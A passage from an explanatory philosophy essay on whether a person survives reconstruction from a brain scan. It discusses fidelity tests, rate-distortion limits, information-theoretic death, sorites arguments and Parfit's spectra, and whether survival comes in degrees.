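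Song has memorised a 26-character passphrase, and a copy of her who misremembered one letter would fail the test. A copy who had just drunk a coffee would pass, because the effect wears off within a day. A copy who had eaten a different breakfast some days earlier would also pass, if neither she nor Song could remember what they had eaten. Song chose the 24-hour limit because she thinks most people would accept losing a day of memories to a medical procedure.

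Ruth's reconstruction fails this test on two counts, since she has lost two years of memories and is noticeably calmer. But Song points out that ordinary people also fail it when compared with themselves a month ago, so failing can't mean that the original has died. The test also doesn't measure how badly someone failed, because getting one letter of a passphrase wrong and forgetting a brother both count as failing. To turn it into a score, we would have to decide how many questions to ask about each part of Ruth's life, which is another way of choosing the weights.

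Nobody can question Ruth once the machine has taken her apart, so the testers need answers she gave beforehand. Ruth herself would not have been perfectly consistent. If she changed one answer in ten when asked again a fortnight later, it would be unfair to expect more than 90% agreement from her reconstruction.

Behavioural tests also can't show whether the reconstruction likes marzipan because Ruth did or because its builders guessed that she did. People who think survival requires the right causal connection would therefore find a perfect score encouraging but not conclusive.

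### How small could the record be?

Anyone who has shrunk a photograph to send it by email has accepted some error in return for a smaller file. The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the limits of this trade in what is now called rate-distortion theory. Let *X* be the original, *Y* the reconstruction and *d*(*X*,*Y*) a number for how bad the mismatch between them is, known as the distortion. The smallest record that keeps the average distortion down to *D* has a size of

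*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*;*Y*), over all reconstructions *Y* with expected distortion E[*d*(*X*,*Y*)] ≤ *D*

Here *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the mutual information, or how many bits of information the reconstruction gives about the original. The formula selects the method that uses the least information about the original while still producing good enough reconstructions.

In the simplest case, the original is a long string of fair coin tosses, each independent of the others, and the distortion is the fraction that the reconstruction gets wrong. For error rates up to a half, the formula then becomes

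*R*(*D*) = 1 + *D* log₂ *D* + (1 − *D*) log₂ (1 − *D*)

A record with no errors needs one bit per toss, but one with 10% of the tosses wrong needs only about 0.53 bits per toss.

This is much better than leaving things out. Someone who stored 80% of the tosses and guessed the rest would also end up with 10% errors, since half the guesses would be wrong, but the record would need 0.8 bits per toss. The efficient method uses a fixed list of strings, chosen so that almost any sequence of tosses is close to at least one of them, and records only which string is closest. Its drawback is that the errors could be anywhere, whereas the person who stored 80% knows exactly which tosses are guesses.

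A person would probably care about that difference. If Ruth woke knowing she had lost two years, she could ask her brother about them. If a tenth of her memories were wrong and she couldn't tell which, she couldn't fully trust any of them, even if the total error were smaller.

Brains also differ from coin tosses in that their parts are not independent. The proteins around a damaged synapse may hold clues to its strength, so a clever builder could do better than the formula for coins suggests. However, the efficient method depends on someone choosing what to record, and no one chooses what is lost when a brain decays for six hours before anyone reaches it.

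Averaging distortion across clients is another problem, because the average ignores how errors are distributed. One procedure might return every client with 10% of their bits wrong. Another might return four clients out of five perfectly and replace the fifth with random bits, half of which would be right by luck. The average distortion is 10% in both cases, but nobody would call the procedures equally good.

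The most important difficulty is choosing a distortion measure, which the formula requires but can't supply. Even counting every synapse equally would give nearly 40% of the score to the cerebellum, which has about 100 trillion of the brain's synapses by Song's figures. The cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement, and few people would mention it if asked what made Ruth Ruth. Builders with limited storage might therefore preserve exactly how she caught a ball but keep less detail in her memories of her brother.

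Someone must decide which errors are worse before the builders can work out how large the record must be. This decision is partly ethical, because it depends on what Ruth and the people close to her have reason to care about. The same decision sets the weights in a fidelity score, but here it determines what the builders keep as well as how they grade the result.

### Information-theoretic death

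The measures so far compare a finished reconstruction with the original. Merkle instead asks whether a good reconstruction is still possible. McKenzie and colleagues write that his term "information-theoretic death" refers to a state in which the information necessary for revival "has been irretrievably lost".

A misreading of a record can be corrected later if the record survives. The eruption of Vesuvius turned the scrolls of a library at Herculaneum to charcoal. Song tells how monks later tried to unroll them using animal hides and glue, failed, and kept the scrolls anyway. Researchers have since succeeded with CT scanners and computers. Similarly, if the builders misread Ruth's anxiety but kept the scan, someone could later correct the mistake. If they deleted the scan after building her, no one could use it to correct their mistakes.

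Correcting a person is more complicated than rereading a scroll. The calm woman may have been alive for ten years by then and may not want to become anxious. Making a second, more accurate Ruth from the scan would leave her as she is, but then there would be two of them. Even so, keeping the record leaves the choice open.

The definition needs limits to be useful. Physicists generally hold that no process completely destroys information, so even cremation would, in principle, leave a person's details scattered through the smoke, heat and light. Song therefore adds to the definition that the information must stay within reasonably accessible bounds around the body. She also proposes a test for preservation methods: people who differ in ways that matter must still differ physically once preserved. If two people with different memories had identical brains after preservation, no future technology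 could recover which memories belonged to whom.

It is much easier to state this standard than to show that a particular brain meets it. Song and Dever describe experiments on cats in which a 30-minute delay after the heart stopped caused extensive damage to synapses, although the tissue often looked fine under an ordinary light microscope. Such damage may still be recoverable. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners of biostasis how long after cardiac arrest it would become impossible, even with future technology, to trace at least 95% of synapses to the cells they came from, if the body was cooled promptly. Most estimated that the chance of this would reach 50% between three hours and five days after the arrest. McKenzie and colleagues call the 95% threshold arbitrary, since nobody knows how many synapses a person can lose before the information is gone.

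Of the 46 people invited to give forecasts, 22 answered in the spring of 2025. On average, they gave a 38% chance that even ideal preservation with present methods would be inadequate and lead to information-theoretic death, and a 35% chance that poor execution of the procedure would cause it. But they gave a 62% chance that brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. That is a much weaker claim than a 62% chance for each client, because a single success would be enough.

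These figures are best treated as the hopes and worries of insiders. The paper's authors include people from Nectome and from Alcor, the largest established cryonics organisation, and they acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. Even so, four respondents said that no indirect measurement of a preserved brain could convince them that it still held the person's information. Another wanted experiments showing that mammals whose connections survive also keep their memories.

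One respondent objected to the question about death because "death is not all or nothing", and answered as if death meant the destruction of at least half of the mind. A record can lose some memories and keep others, so the information needed to recover a person can disappear gradually, whether or not a person can die gradually.

### Filling in what is missing

Infill is harmless, or even helpful, when the missing detail has left traces elsewhere. For example, the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptors of a certain kind it has. If the receptors had decayed, the builders could estimate their number from the size of the synapse or from another protein that helps to hold them in place. This estimate would recover something of Ruth, because if her synapse had been stronger, those traces and the estimate would have been different too.

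If the builders had used the average strength for that type of synapse, they would have got the same answer for every person. Checking whether the answer depends on the person is a good way to tell recovery from substitution. A builder could test any method of infill by hiding known details of several people and checking whether the method restores the differences between them or only produces plausible details for each. Substitution isn't always a loss. For example, chemical preservation can shrink the gaps between brain cells, and restoring them to their typical size seems harmless because the gaps vary in life without people losing their memories.

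Most infill would lie between the two extremes, combining some evidence about Ruth with a good deal of averaging, which can greatly mute her unusual traits. Suppose Ruth was two standard deviations more anxious than average, which would put her above about 98% of people. According to *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, researchers have used Facebook posts to predict 9–17% of the variation in people's scores on five broad personality traits, one of which covers anxiety. If the builders had a source that explained 15% and always chose the statistically best guess, people as anxious as Ruth would come back on average only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean (0.15 × 2), even though nobody had decided to make them calmer.

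The builders could instead pick at random from the values the evidence allows. Their reconstructions would then be more convincing, because they would vary as much as real people do and include some very anxious ones, but on the whole they would be further from their originals.

Genes, writings and other people's memories could all narrow the range. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in measured human traits to genetic differences, on average. But identical twins, who have almost the same genes, don't have each other's memories. Ruth's letters would preserve some of what she chose to write down. Her brother could describe how she behaved with him, but his account would include his mistakes, and he might know little about how she behaved at work.

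The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed reconstructing people entirely from records of this kind, including recordings and any brain scans made during life. He thinks a machine far more intelligent than humans might be able to reconstruct much of a person from them, because the general structure of human brains limits what each person could have been like. If the reconstruction functioned just as the original had, an optimist about survival could compare being reconstructed to waking from a long coma.

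The obvious objection is that the result would resemble a well-briefed actor. An actor who had read every letter Ruth wrote could answer questions about her school and her job, but would have to improvise if asked about an afternoon that nobody recorded. A reconstruction from the same letters would have to improvise too. Unlike the actor, who has a life of her own, the reconstruction would have no other past and would sincerely believe that she was Ruth, but her sincerity would not make her account of that afternoon any more accurate.

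Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already allow a crude version of this experiment. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* mentions that GPT-2, a small early model, imitated the essay's author after training on years of chat logs. The author reacted with horror, then laughter. In a more systematic 2024 test, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

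When the researchers gave the model only basic demographic facts about each person, such as age and sex, it still scored about 71%. Most of its success came from knowing what people of a certain kind tend to say, and the two hours of interview added about 14 points. A high score on questions that most people answer predictably is weak evidence that the model has captured anything individual. A better test would use only questions on which Ruth differed from people like her.

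Such models also answer questions about things the interview never covered, often in the same confident tone. Ruth's builders could keep a list of which details came from evidence about her and which from the average, so that her brother would at least know which of her stories to check.

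## Is there a point at which one more small change means death?

Suppose Ruth's builders list every detail they got wrong or took from the average person. One entry would hardly show that Ruth had died. It is also hard to believe that she could survive a thousand such changes but not a thousand and one. But if one more change never means death, she survives however long the list grows, even when it covers everything about her.

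Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. In the original version, someone removes the grains from a heap of sand one at a time. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so even a single grain would have to count as a heap. In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer separates two assumptions in arguments like this. The initiation premise is that the first item in the series has the property in question. The tolerance premise is that if any item has the property, so does the next.

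To construct a series for Ruth, imagine that the builders also have a scan of a stranger called Agnes, and can swap any detail of Ruth's for the matching detail of Agnes's. Reconstruction 0 is a perfect copy of Ruth. Each later reconstruction has one more of Agnes's details, and the last, number *N*, has Agnes's looks, memories and character throughout. The builders will make only one of them. The argument is then:

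1. Ruth survives as reconstruction 0.
2. For every number *n* below *N*, if Ruth survives as reconstruction *n*, she also survives as reconstruction *n* + 1.
3. Therefore, Ruth survives as reconstruction *N*.

The conclusion is absurd, because reconstruction *N* is a copy of Agnes. But it follows from the premises, since applying the tolerance premise *N* times leads from the perfect copy to reconstruction *N*.

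The same premise can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Ruth surely does not survive as reconstruction *N*. She can't survive as the one before it either, or the tolerance premise would imply that she survives as *N*. If we repeat this step all the way back, we conclude that Ruth dies even if the copy is perfect. So anyone who thinks that she survives as the perfect copy, but not as the copy of Agnes, has to reject the tolerance premise. In ordinary logic, that means accepting that for some exact number *n*, Ruth survives as reconstruction *n* but dies if the builders make the next one instead. This is the most literal form of the threshold view, on which Ruth survives entirely if fidelity is high enough and otherwise not at all.

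### Fear of future pain

Someone might accept that Ruth survives any amount of mental change, and so deny that the conclusion is absurd. *The Self and the Future* (1970), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, contains the best-known argument that she does. Unger's appeal to fear is in the same tradition.

Williams imagines a captor who tells him that he will be tortured tomorrow, and then adds a series of predictions. The first is that Williams will have forgotten the announcement by the time the torture starts. This is no comfort, because people can forget a warning and still suffer what it warned them about. He will have forgotten everything else he now remembers, too. That is no comfort either, since anyone would dread waking from an accident in agony and with total amnesia. He will have false memories in place of the old ones, as if he had gone mad and thought he was George IV.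 Finally, the false memories will exactly fit the past of another living person, because the captor will have copied them from that person's brain. Williams thinks he should still be afraid after each prediction, and that the mental changes only add to the horror.

Williams chose physical pain carefully, because it does not depend on a person's beliefs or character in the way that some other kinds of distress do. If someone who is terrified of heights learns that he will be on a mountain tomorrow, but will have lost his fear by then, he no longer has the same reason to dread it. But as Williams points out, what a person thinks about his past has no effect on whether he can feel pain, and only a state like unconsciousness would prevent it.

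Williams had already described the same events in a way that supports the opposite view. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that gives each body the other's memories and character. Afterwards, one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Suppose A selfishly asks for the money to go to whoever wakes in B's body. If it does, that person will remember making the choice and be delighted with it, so A seems to have moved to B's body and chosen well. The torture story is half of this exchange, told to the person whose body will be tortured. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on this contrast. People tend to think that a person stays with the body when they imagine the case from the inside, and that a person goes with the mind when they imagine it from the outside.

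The torture story doesn't help Ruth much. The victim's brain stays intact throughout, so it is natural to expect the same person to feel the pain, but Ruth's machine takes her brain apart before anyone makes a change.

### Changing the mind, the body and both

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned Williams's few large steps into many small ones. A surgeon flips switches that alter the mind of a patient who is conscious and in pain. Flipping the first two removes a few of the patient's memories, gives him a few of Napoleon's, and makes him more bad-tempered and less upset by the sight of people being killed. If the surgeon flips every switch, the resulting person is just like Napoleon and has no psychological connection to the patient. Parfit calls this range of possible operations the psychological spectrum. If no small change can kill the patient, he survives even when the surgeon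 flips every switch.

Williams could welcome that result, since it agrees with his argument, but Parfit's physical spectrum is a difficulty for him. In each case on this spectrum, surgeons replace some of a patient's cells with exact duplicates, and his psychology stays the same. In one operation they replace 1% of his brain and body, in others 50% or 99%, and in the last they destroy everything and build a replica out of new matter. If replacing slightly more can never kill the patient, he survives the last operation too. Reasoning by small steps therefore seems to show that a person can survive without his psychology and also without his brain.

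The combined spectrum blocks one way of accepting both results, which is to hold that either kind of continuity is enough. In this spectrum, surgeons replace the patient's cells with different ones, copied from a record of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty. If they replace only a few, the patient has some of Garbo's memories, eyes a little more like hers and a new enjoyment of acting. At the far end, they destroy him completely and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Nothing of his brain or his mind is left, so nobody can reasonably say that he survived. If Williams's kind of reasoning worked all along this spectrum, it would prove that he did survive, which is false.

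Ruth's series ends the same way. Even the perfect reconstruction has none of her original matter, and reconstruction *N* has none of her psychology either. People who think she can survive as a reconstruction therefore can't say that she survives throughout the series because her brain does.

Pummer gives a shorter version of the combined spectrum. Derek walks into an operating room at 9:12 a.m., and someone walks out at 9:13. During that minute, a scientist runs her finger along a row of a hundred switches, or a billion, and flips as many as she likes. Derek walks out if she flips one, and Greta does if she flips them all.

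No experiment could reveal what happens in between. Parfit imagines having surgeons replace half of his cells so that he can report the result, but everyone in the physical spectrum would claim to be him, whether or not it was true. In the combined spectrum, someone would be the first to deny being him, but that would not settle the matter either, because the surgeons might only have changed what the patient believed about his name. Ruth's testers have the same problem, however many questions they ask.

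Parfit's cases depend on psychological connections being able to fade by any amount as the brain changes. Injury and dementia provide good evidence for this, since they leave people with every degree of memory and character. It's less certain that a brain made half from Derek's cells and half from Greta's would work at all. Even if it wouldn't, the problem would remain, because a brain with slightly fewer of Greta's cells presumably would work.

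### A hidden line or many possible lines

Epistemicists believe that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. For example, they think some number of grains makes a heap when one fewer would not. On a common version of the view, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but their usage is too complicated for anyone to work out where the boundary is. An epistemicist might say that Derek survives 47 switches and dies at the 48th, although no one could know this. Suikkanen notes that Roy Sorensen raised an objection of this kind to Parfit's argument in 1988, and that Torin Alter and Stuart Rachels later defended Parfit.

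Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic and implies that every case has a definite answer. People are also ignorant of many facts. But Parfit finds it hard to believe that one of these trivial changes could make the difference between life and death, or that there is a line for which there could never be any evidence. He thinks the two claims together are extremely implausible.

If usage fixes the line, there is a further problem. Had English speakers used "same person" slightly differently, the line might have fallen at 49 switches instead of 47. Derek would have counted as a survivor after 48 switches, even though everything in the operating room was the same. Nobody minds if linguistic habits determine how many grains make a heap, but someone waiting for the operation would not expect them to determine whether he survives.

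Supervaluationists say that many exact lines fit our concepts equally well, so they don't need to pick out a single hidden one. A claim is true if it holds whichever of these lines we use, false if it fails whichever we use, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose the lines that fit in Derek's case run from 30 switches to 60. Then it is true that he survives 20 switches, false that he survives 70, and indeterminate whether he survives 45.

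This also makes the tolerance premise false. Each permitted line has a last switch that Derek survives, so it is true that one more switch sometimes makes the difference, but this isn't true of any particular switch. Critics find that very odd, like saying truly that one of the guests broke a vase when no guest had broken it. Supervaluationists reply that it sounds odd only because people expect a vague word to have a single hidden meaning.

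This reply may not comfort a patient much. If Derek asks whether he will survive 45 switches, he wants to know what will happen to him. The surgeons can tell him only how people could use the word "Derek", since he will survive on some ways of drawing the line and won't on others.

### Questions without answers

Parfit himself replies that Derek's question is empty in the middle cases. As with the trees and the copse, anyone who knows the details already knows everything that happened. His example is a club that stops meeting. Some years later, several members start meeting again under the same name and rules. Unless the old rules covered the situation, there may be no answer to whether this is the original club or a new one exactly like it.

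In the same way, if the scientist flips half the switches, Derek can know exactly which of his memories, traits and cells the person who walks out will have. "Derek will survive" and "Derek will die" are then two descriptions of the same outcome. This view is compatible with supervaluationism, which mainly explains how to reason with vague words. Parfit adds that there is no further difference in what could happen behind the vagueness. Some philosophers would rather say that Derek survives to a degree.

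Pummer distinguishes this from a deeper kind of indeterminacy. It might be unsettled today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but a battle and no battle are plainly different outcomes. If survival were like that, Derek would still have a great deal to wonder about after learning everything about his cells and memories, whereas on Parfit's view he would have nothing left to wonder about.

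Parfit admits that this is hard to believe. Suppose Derek learns that whoever walks out will be in agony. He will want to know whether he is going to feel it, and "there is no answer" seems like a refusal to tell him. *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that it can't be indeterminate whether I see something. Suppose the person who wakes is in a white room. If it were indeterminate whether I am that person, it would also be indeterminate whether I see the room. The notes conclude that it can't be indeterminate whether I am that person.

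Parfit can reply that someone definitely sees the white room and has no doubt about seeing it, and that the only indeterminate matter is whether "Derek" is the right name for that person. This is a good reply if the experience and its connections to Derek's earlier life are all there is. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks "Will it be me?" is a question about something more, but anyone who thinks so already rejects reductionism.

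Parfit was unable to solve a more technical problem. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that if the middle cases are indeterminate, there must be a last case in which Derek definitely survives, followed by the first indeterminate one, and another exact boundary where the indeterminate cases give way to definite death. Parfit thought it incredible that one sharp line could divide the spectrum in two, but he now seemed to need two lines to divide it in three. In the example above, these lines come after switches 30 and 60, so supervaluationists have to explain them too. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) replied that there are borderline cases of borderline cases, and that he did not know how to handle them. He was still sure that the problem could not show that every question has an answer. He is probably right, because the same objection applies to heaps, and few people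 conclude from it that one exact number of grains makes a heap. But the objection weakens his complaint about sharp lines, since he has not shown how his own view can avoid them.

### Can it be indeterminate whether anyone is conscious?

The white room argument gets much of its force from the idea that consciousness is either present or absent. Pummer thinks consciousness may differ from heaps in this way. If a doctor anaesthetises a patient very gradually, it may be hard to tell when the patient stops being conscious, but at each moment it seems that either there is something it is like to be her or there is not. Being half asleep is not a state in between, because a faint and confused sensation is still a sensation.

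There is a reason to distrust that intuition. The patient's brain activity changes gradually as the drug takes effect. If her consciousness is that activity, it is hard to see what could determine the exact moment it ends, just as it is hard to see what could determine Derek's last survivable switch. Someone who is certain that there must be an exact moment may have to give up the idea that consciousness is just brain activity.

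Even if consciousness is always either present or absent, this does not establish a point at which Derek dies. A conscious person walks out of the operating room however many switches the scientist flips, and the disagreement is about who that person is.

A sharp limit to consciousness would matter more if the builders removed Ruth's details without replacing them. The series might then end with a brain too sparse to feel anything, and one reconstruction would be the last conscious one. On a psychological view, Ruth could hardly survive past that point. But she might have died long before it, since the last few conscious reconstructions might have no memories, plans or affections, and little to connect them with her in particular.

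### A further fact that is always settled

People who insist there must be an answer about Derek himself, not only about whether someone is conscious, usually think that being the same person is a further fact, which holds either completely or not at all. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, counts the philosopher Richard Swinburne among the defenders of this view and thinks that most people are at least strongly inclined to accept it.

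If Swinburne is right, fidelity has little to do with survival. A reconstruction would be Ruth if the further fact held and someone else if it did not, however accurate it was. Swinburne also thought that continuity without this fact had no value in itself. Parfit compares continuity to the moon, which looks insignificant next to the sun in daytime but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets. Similarly, if there is no further fact, continuity may be what matters most.

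Parfit concedes that the world could have provided evidence for a further fact of this kind. For example, every brain injury might have either left the person fundamentally unchanged or produced a completely new person. Real injuries don't follow this pattern, but if they did, surgeons working along the combined spectrum would find a critical point at which all the patient's memories and traits vanished together. We could explain this by supposing that a soul carried his psychology and left at that moment.

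Believers in the soul can reply that it does not carry psychology at all, so it could leave without any noticeable change. But then it might leave at any time. Someone's soul could be replaced while he was reading a page, and the new person, with the same memories, would finish the page without noticing. It is hard to see how anyone could then know that people survive a night's sleep, let alone a reconstruction.

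Some philosophers reject souls but still think there must always be a definite answer to whether a person has survived. Parfit asks them what could make the original person survive in one case of the combined spectrum and die in the next. Without a soul or something similar, the two cases differ only in one small group of cells and the few memories or traits that depend on it.

### When a small difference has an enormous effect

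Pummer uses the term "hypersensitivity" for cases where a slight difference in one kind of property makes a radical difference in another. In one of his examples, a person deserves hell rather than heaven only because he uttered one more mild obscenity. Pummer uses the idea in an argument about the value of larger and smaller populations, but it also helps to explain why a sharp line between life and death is so hard to accept. If Derek could survive 47 switches but not 48, one more changed detail would determine whether he went home to his family or died.

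Many sharp boundaries do not involve hypersensitivity. Where the voting age is eighteen, one day's difference in age can decide whether someone can vote, but this large difference in rights depends on the law as well as on the extra day. A small change that causes bigger ones is not puzzling either. Removing one brick from a wall may bring down the whole building, because the other bricks then move.

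Ruth's builders might find thresholds of this second, causal kind. If one more missing connection caused a fatal seizure, nobody would be puzzled that so small a loss had killed her. A sharp line is puzzling when the reconstructions on both sides of it wake up, talk and behave almost identically. Someone who believes in souls could say that even this line is causal, because the 48th switch drove Derek's soul away. The reconstructions on either side would then differ greatly, though it would still be strange that this particular switch had such an effect.

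If there are no souls, defenders of a sharp line must either deny that missing it by one connection is the disaster people fear when they fear death, or accept that survival is hypersensitive, meaning that a slight difference in connections can make a great difference to whether that disaster occurs. Compare a heap of sand. Whether some sand is a heap may simply consist in whether there are enough grains. Having just enough grains is only slightly different from having one too few, so a heap is only slightly different from something just short of a heap. In the same way, if survival simply consists in having enough connections, just surviving is only slightly different from just failing to survive.

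Saying that the line's location is indeterminate does not help much. Pummer compares it with a hundred possible worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, although ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. This would be no less baffling if it were indeterminate which world was the exception. Similarly, saying that no particular switch is the fatal one avoids arbitrarily choosing the 48th, but it still implies that a single switch makes the difference between survival and death.

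Parfit avoids this objection because he thinks neighbouring cases differ only slightly in everything that matters. Opponents can reply that he does so by denying what seemed obvious at the start, that it matters enormously whether the person who wakes will be you.

### Drawing the line ourselves

A court might have to decide whether the new woman could keep Ruth's house before philosophers agreed about vagueness. It could do so by choosing a number, as legislatures do with the voting age. Parfit has no objection to this and calls it a "tidy-minded" version of his own view. But he argues that an arbitrarily chosen line can't show what matters. It would be irrational to treat a reconstruction just above the line as if it were as good as ordinary survival, and one just below it as if it were as bad as ordinary death, when the only important difference between them is where someone chose to draw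 the line.

Parfit drew such a line when he set the threshold for strong connectedness at half the usual number of daily connections. A single connection between one day and the next is not enough for the same person to exist on both. He thought nobody could plausibly define exactly how many are enough, but claimed that half would be.

On a strict reading, this means that half the connections are enough, but not that fewer would be too few. Suikkanen, however, treats half as a minimum. Suppose that nearly everyone keeps at least 6,000 connections from one day to the next. A reconstruction that keeps 3,000 then passes. One that keeps 2,999 fails on Suikkanen's reading, but does not clearly fail on the strict one. The extra connection might be Ruth's memory of where she left her umbrella, and her brother would have no reason to welcome a woman who had that memory but mourn if she lacked it.

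The threshold also depends on other people. If everyone else's memory improved and they kept 10,000 connections from one day to the next, the threshold would rise to 5,000. A reconstruction with 4,000 connections would have passed before but would now fail, although nothing about her or Ruth had changed. This is harmless in a rule of thumb for telling ordinary continuity from a serious break, but it would be very strange if whether somebody had died depended on how well other people remember things.

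### Copies of copies

The reconstructions in Ruth's series are alternatives, and the builders make only one of them. Small losses can also follow one another in time. Suppose that someone scans the new Ruth and rebuilds her from the new scan, then does the same with the result, and that each rebuild loses 1% of the remaining connections to the original. For simplicity, suppose that a rebuild without any loss would preserve as many connections as an ordinary day does. After *n* rebuilds, the fraction left is

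0.99ⁿ

Every rebuild passes Parfit's test, because it keeps 99% of the previous version's connections and the test requires only half. But 50.5% of the original connections are left after 68 rebuilds, slightly less than 50% after 69, and less than 1% after 459. A better machine that lost only 0.1% per rebuild would delay this, but the total would still fall below half after 693 rebuilds, which is less than two years for someone rebuilt every night.

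If identity depends on continuity, the 69th copy is still Ruth, and so is the 459th, as long as there is never more than one of her at a time. Each copy is strongly connected to the one before, so the chain is unbroken, as it was between the boy in the orchard and the old general. Parfit's comparison with family shows why this may not be much consolation. If every relative of a relative is also a relative, then the birds outside the window are our relatives, because we share distant ancestors with them. But nobody thinks that a will dividing an estate among the owner's relatives should give the birds as much as the children. Similarly, the 459th copy may be Ruth, in a sense that has no degrees, and still be as distantly connected to the original as the birds are to us.

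Ordinary lives lose connections too, and Parfit had few connections to himself twenty years earlier. But people usually gain new memories and convictions as the old ones fade, and many of these come from what they have done and cared about. Someone could make 69 successive copies of Ruth too quickly for any of them to gain new memories or convictions. If the builders filled each gap with details from a typical human, those details would have replaced about half of what was once hers by the end.

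Requiring every copy to have at least half of the first Ruth's connections fails as a definition of numerical identity, in the same way as direct memory did in the general's case. On that rule, the 68th copy is Ruth and the 69th is not. But the 69th keeps 99% of what the 68th had, so by the same rule those two are the same person, and the 69th must also be Ruth. The rule can still serve as a limit on how much of Ruth the builders are allowed to lose.

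Anyone who promises to keep a reconstruction within a tolerance therefore has to say whether they will measure change from the last version or from the original. A limit of 1% per rebuild allows any total loss if there are enough rebuilds, and an operator who wanted a different Ruth could get one without exceeding it. A limit of 20% measured from the original would allow 22 rebuilds at 1% each. After that, the builders would have to stop or go back to the first scan, which would restore the lost connections but erase everything the later Ruths had lived through.

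## Can a person partly survive?

If the scientist flips half of Derek's switches, perhaps Derek half survives. This is the degree view, on which a later person can be partly the original. No single switch has to be fatal, because each one reduces his survival only a little. But it isn't obvious what half surviving would amount to, since a patient who asks whether he will survive an operation expects a yes or a no, not a fraction.

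In *Surviving, to Some Degree*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2020) consider what risks people might take if they had backups. They describe a few characters whose choices seem neither strange nor irrational, without claiming to know how everyone would behave. They argue that the view that survival comes in degrees best explains those characters' choices.

### A miner with a backup

Freddie works for a mining company that scans its miners. If a collapse destroys a miner's body and brain, the company builds a replacement from the latest scan. The replacement remembers nothing that happened after that scan. Freddie takes more risks than he would without a backup, but fewer than he would if a collapse could not hurt him at all. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that he thinks of the replacement as himself, but less than 100% himself. The backup would give him no reason to be bolder if he thought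 of the replacement as a stranger, and he would have no reason to mind a painless collapse if he thought of the replacement as completely himself. When the company saves money by scanning its miners only once a year, Freddie becomes more cautious as his scan gets older.

In ordinary decision theory, Freddie would multiply each payoff by its probability. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller have him also multiply the payoff by the degree to which the person who receives it is him. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mine will collapse. Mining brings 100 units of well-being, either to Freddie or to his replacement, and going for coffee instead brings 50.

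| Choice | Mine collapses (80%) | Mine holds (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, with a replacement who is 0.9 Freddie | 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 | 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20 | 92 |
| Mine, with a replacement who is 0.25 Freddie | 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20 | 40 |
| Go for coffee | 0.8 × 1 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 1 × 50 = 10 | 50 |

If *d* is the degree to which the replacement would be Freddie, mining is worth 80*d* + 20 and going for coffee is worth 50. Mining is therefore the better choice only when *d* is above 0.375. Freddie should mine soon after a scan, when *d* is 0.9, but go for coffee nine months later, when it has fallen to 0.25.

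Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also suggest a figure of 0.5 after six months. A straight line through their figures for six and nine months crosses 0.375 at seven and a half months and reaches zero after a year. These figures are only illustrations, and they expect miners to differ, but the decline is implausibly steep. If Freddie is forty, losing nine months leaves him with about 98% of his past and presumably nearly all of his character, so it would be odd to call the result a quarter of him. On the same line, Ruth's reconstruction, which lacks two years, would not be Ruth at all.

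The table also leaves out the value of the rest of Freddie's life. Suppose this is worth 1,000 units to whoever lives it. With a recent scan, mining is then worth 0.92 × 1,100 = 1,012, and coffee is worth 1,050. Freddie should refuse to mine even when the replacement would be 0.9 him, because he would be risking a tenth of his future for 50 extra units. The method still works, but it supports much less risk-taking than it did with the original numbers.

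### Jenny's happier backup

Jenny was happy when the company last scanned her, but her life has gone badly since. If she goes for coffee tomorrow, she will get 5 units of well-being from it. A replacement built from the scan of that happier Jenny would get 100 from the same coffee, but it would be only 0.1 Jenny and could exist only if she destroyed her present body. Multiplying well-being by the degree to which Jenny survives gives 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the replacement and 5 for carrying on. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that, other things being equal, it would be rational for Jenny to choose the replacement.

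Many people will take this as evidence against the arithmetic. By Jenny's own estimate, nine-tenths of her would be gone, and someone who wants to be free of a trauma usually wants to be there afterwards to enjoy it. The result also depends on comparing only a single day. Unhappy people often misjudge how long their unhappiness will last, and if Jenny recovered enough to get more than 10 units from a coffee, carrying on would score higher.

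### Lost memories, or doubt about who wakes

Freddie's caution has other possible explanations. He might think he would survive a collapse completely, but regard losing nine months of memories as bad for him. The extra money from mining might then compensate him for the risk of losing a few weeks of memories, but not nine months.

This explanation can fit the original figures exactly. If Freddie survives completely but losing his memories is as bad for him as losing 75 units, mining is worth 100 − 0.8 × 75 = 40, the same as when the replacement is 0.25 him. But the two explanations lead to different choices if both payoffs double. On the degree view, mining is then worth 80 and coffee 100, so he should still choose coffee. If the memory loss is still equivalent to losing 75 units, mining is worth 200 − 0.8 × 75 = 140, and he should go back to the mine. Offering miners higher stakes could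 therefore show which explanation fits them.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller propose a different test. Freddie knows that in six months the company will rebuild him, with equal probability, from either a scan made now or one made shortly before the rebuilding. He must now divide some benefits between the two possible replacements. If he wants to compensate for lost memories, they argue, he will give more to the one from the older scan, who would have lost more. They predict that many people would favour the one from the newer scan, and they count even an equal split as evidence that compensation isn't the motive.

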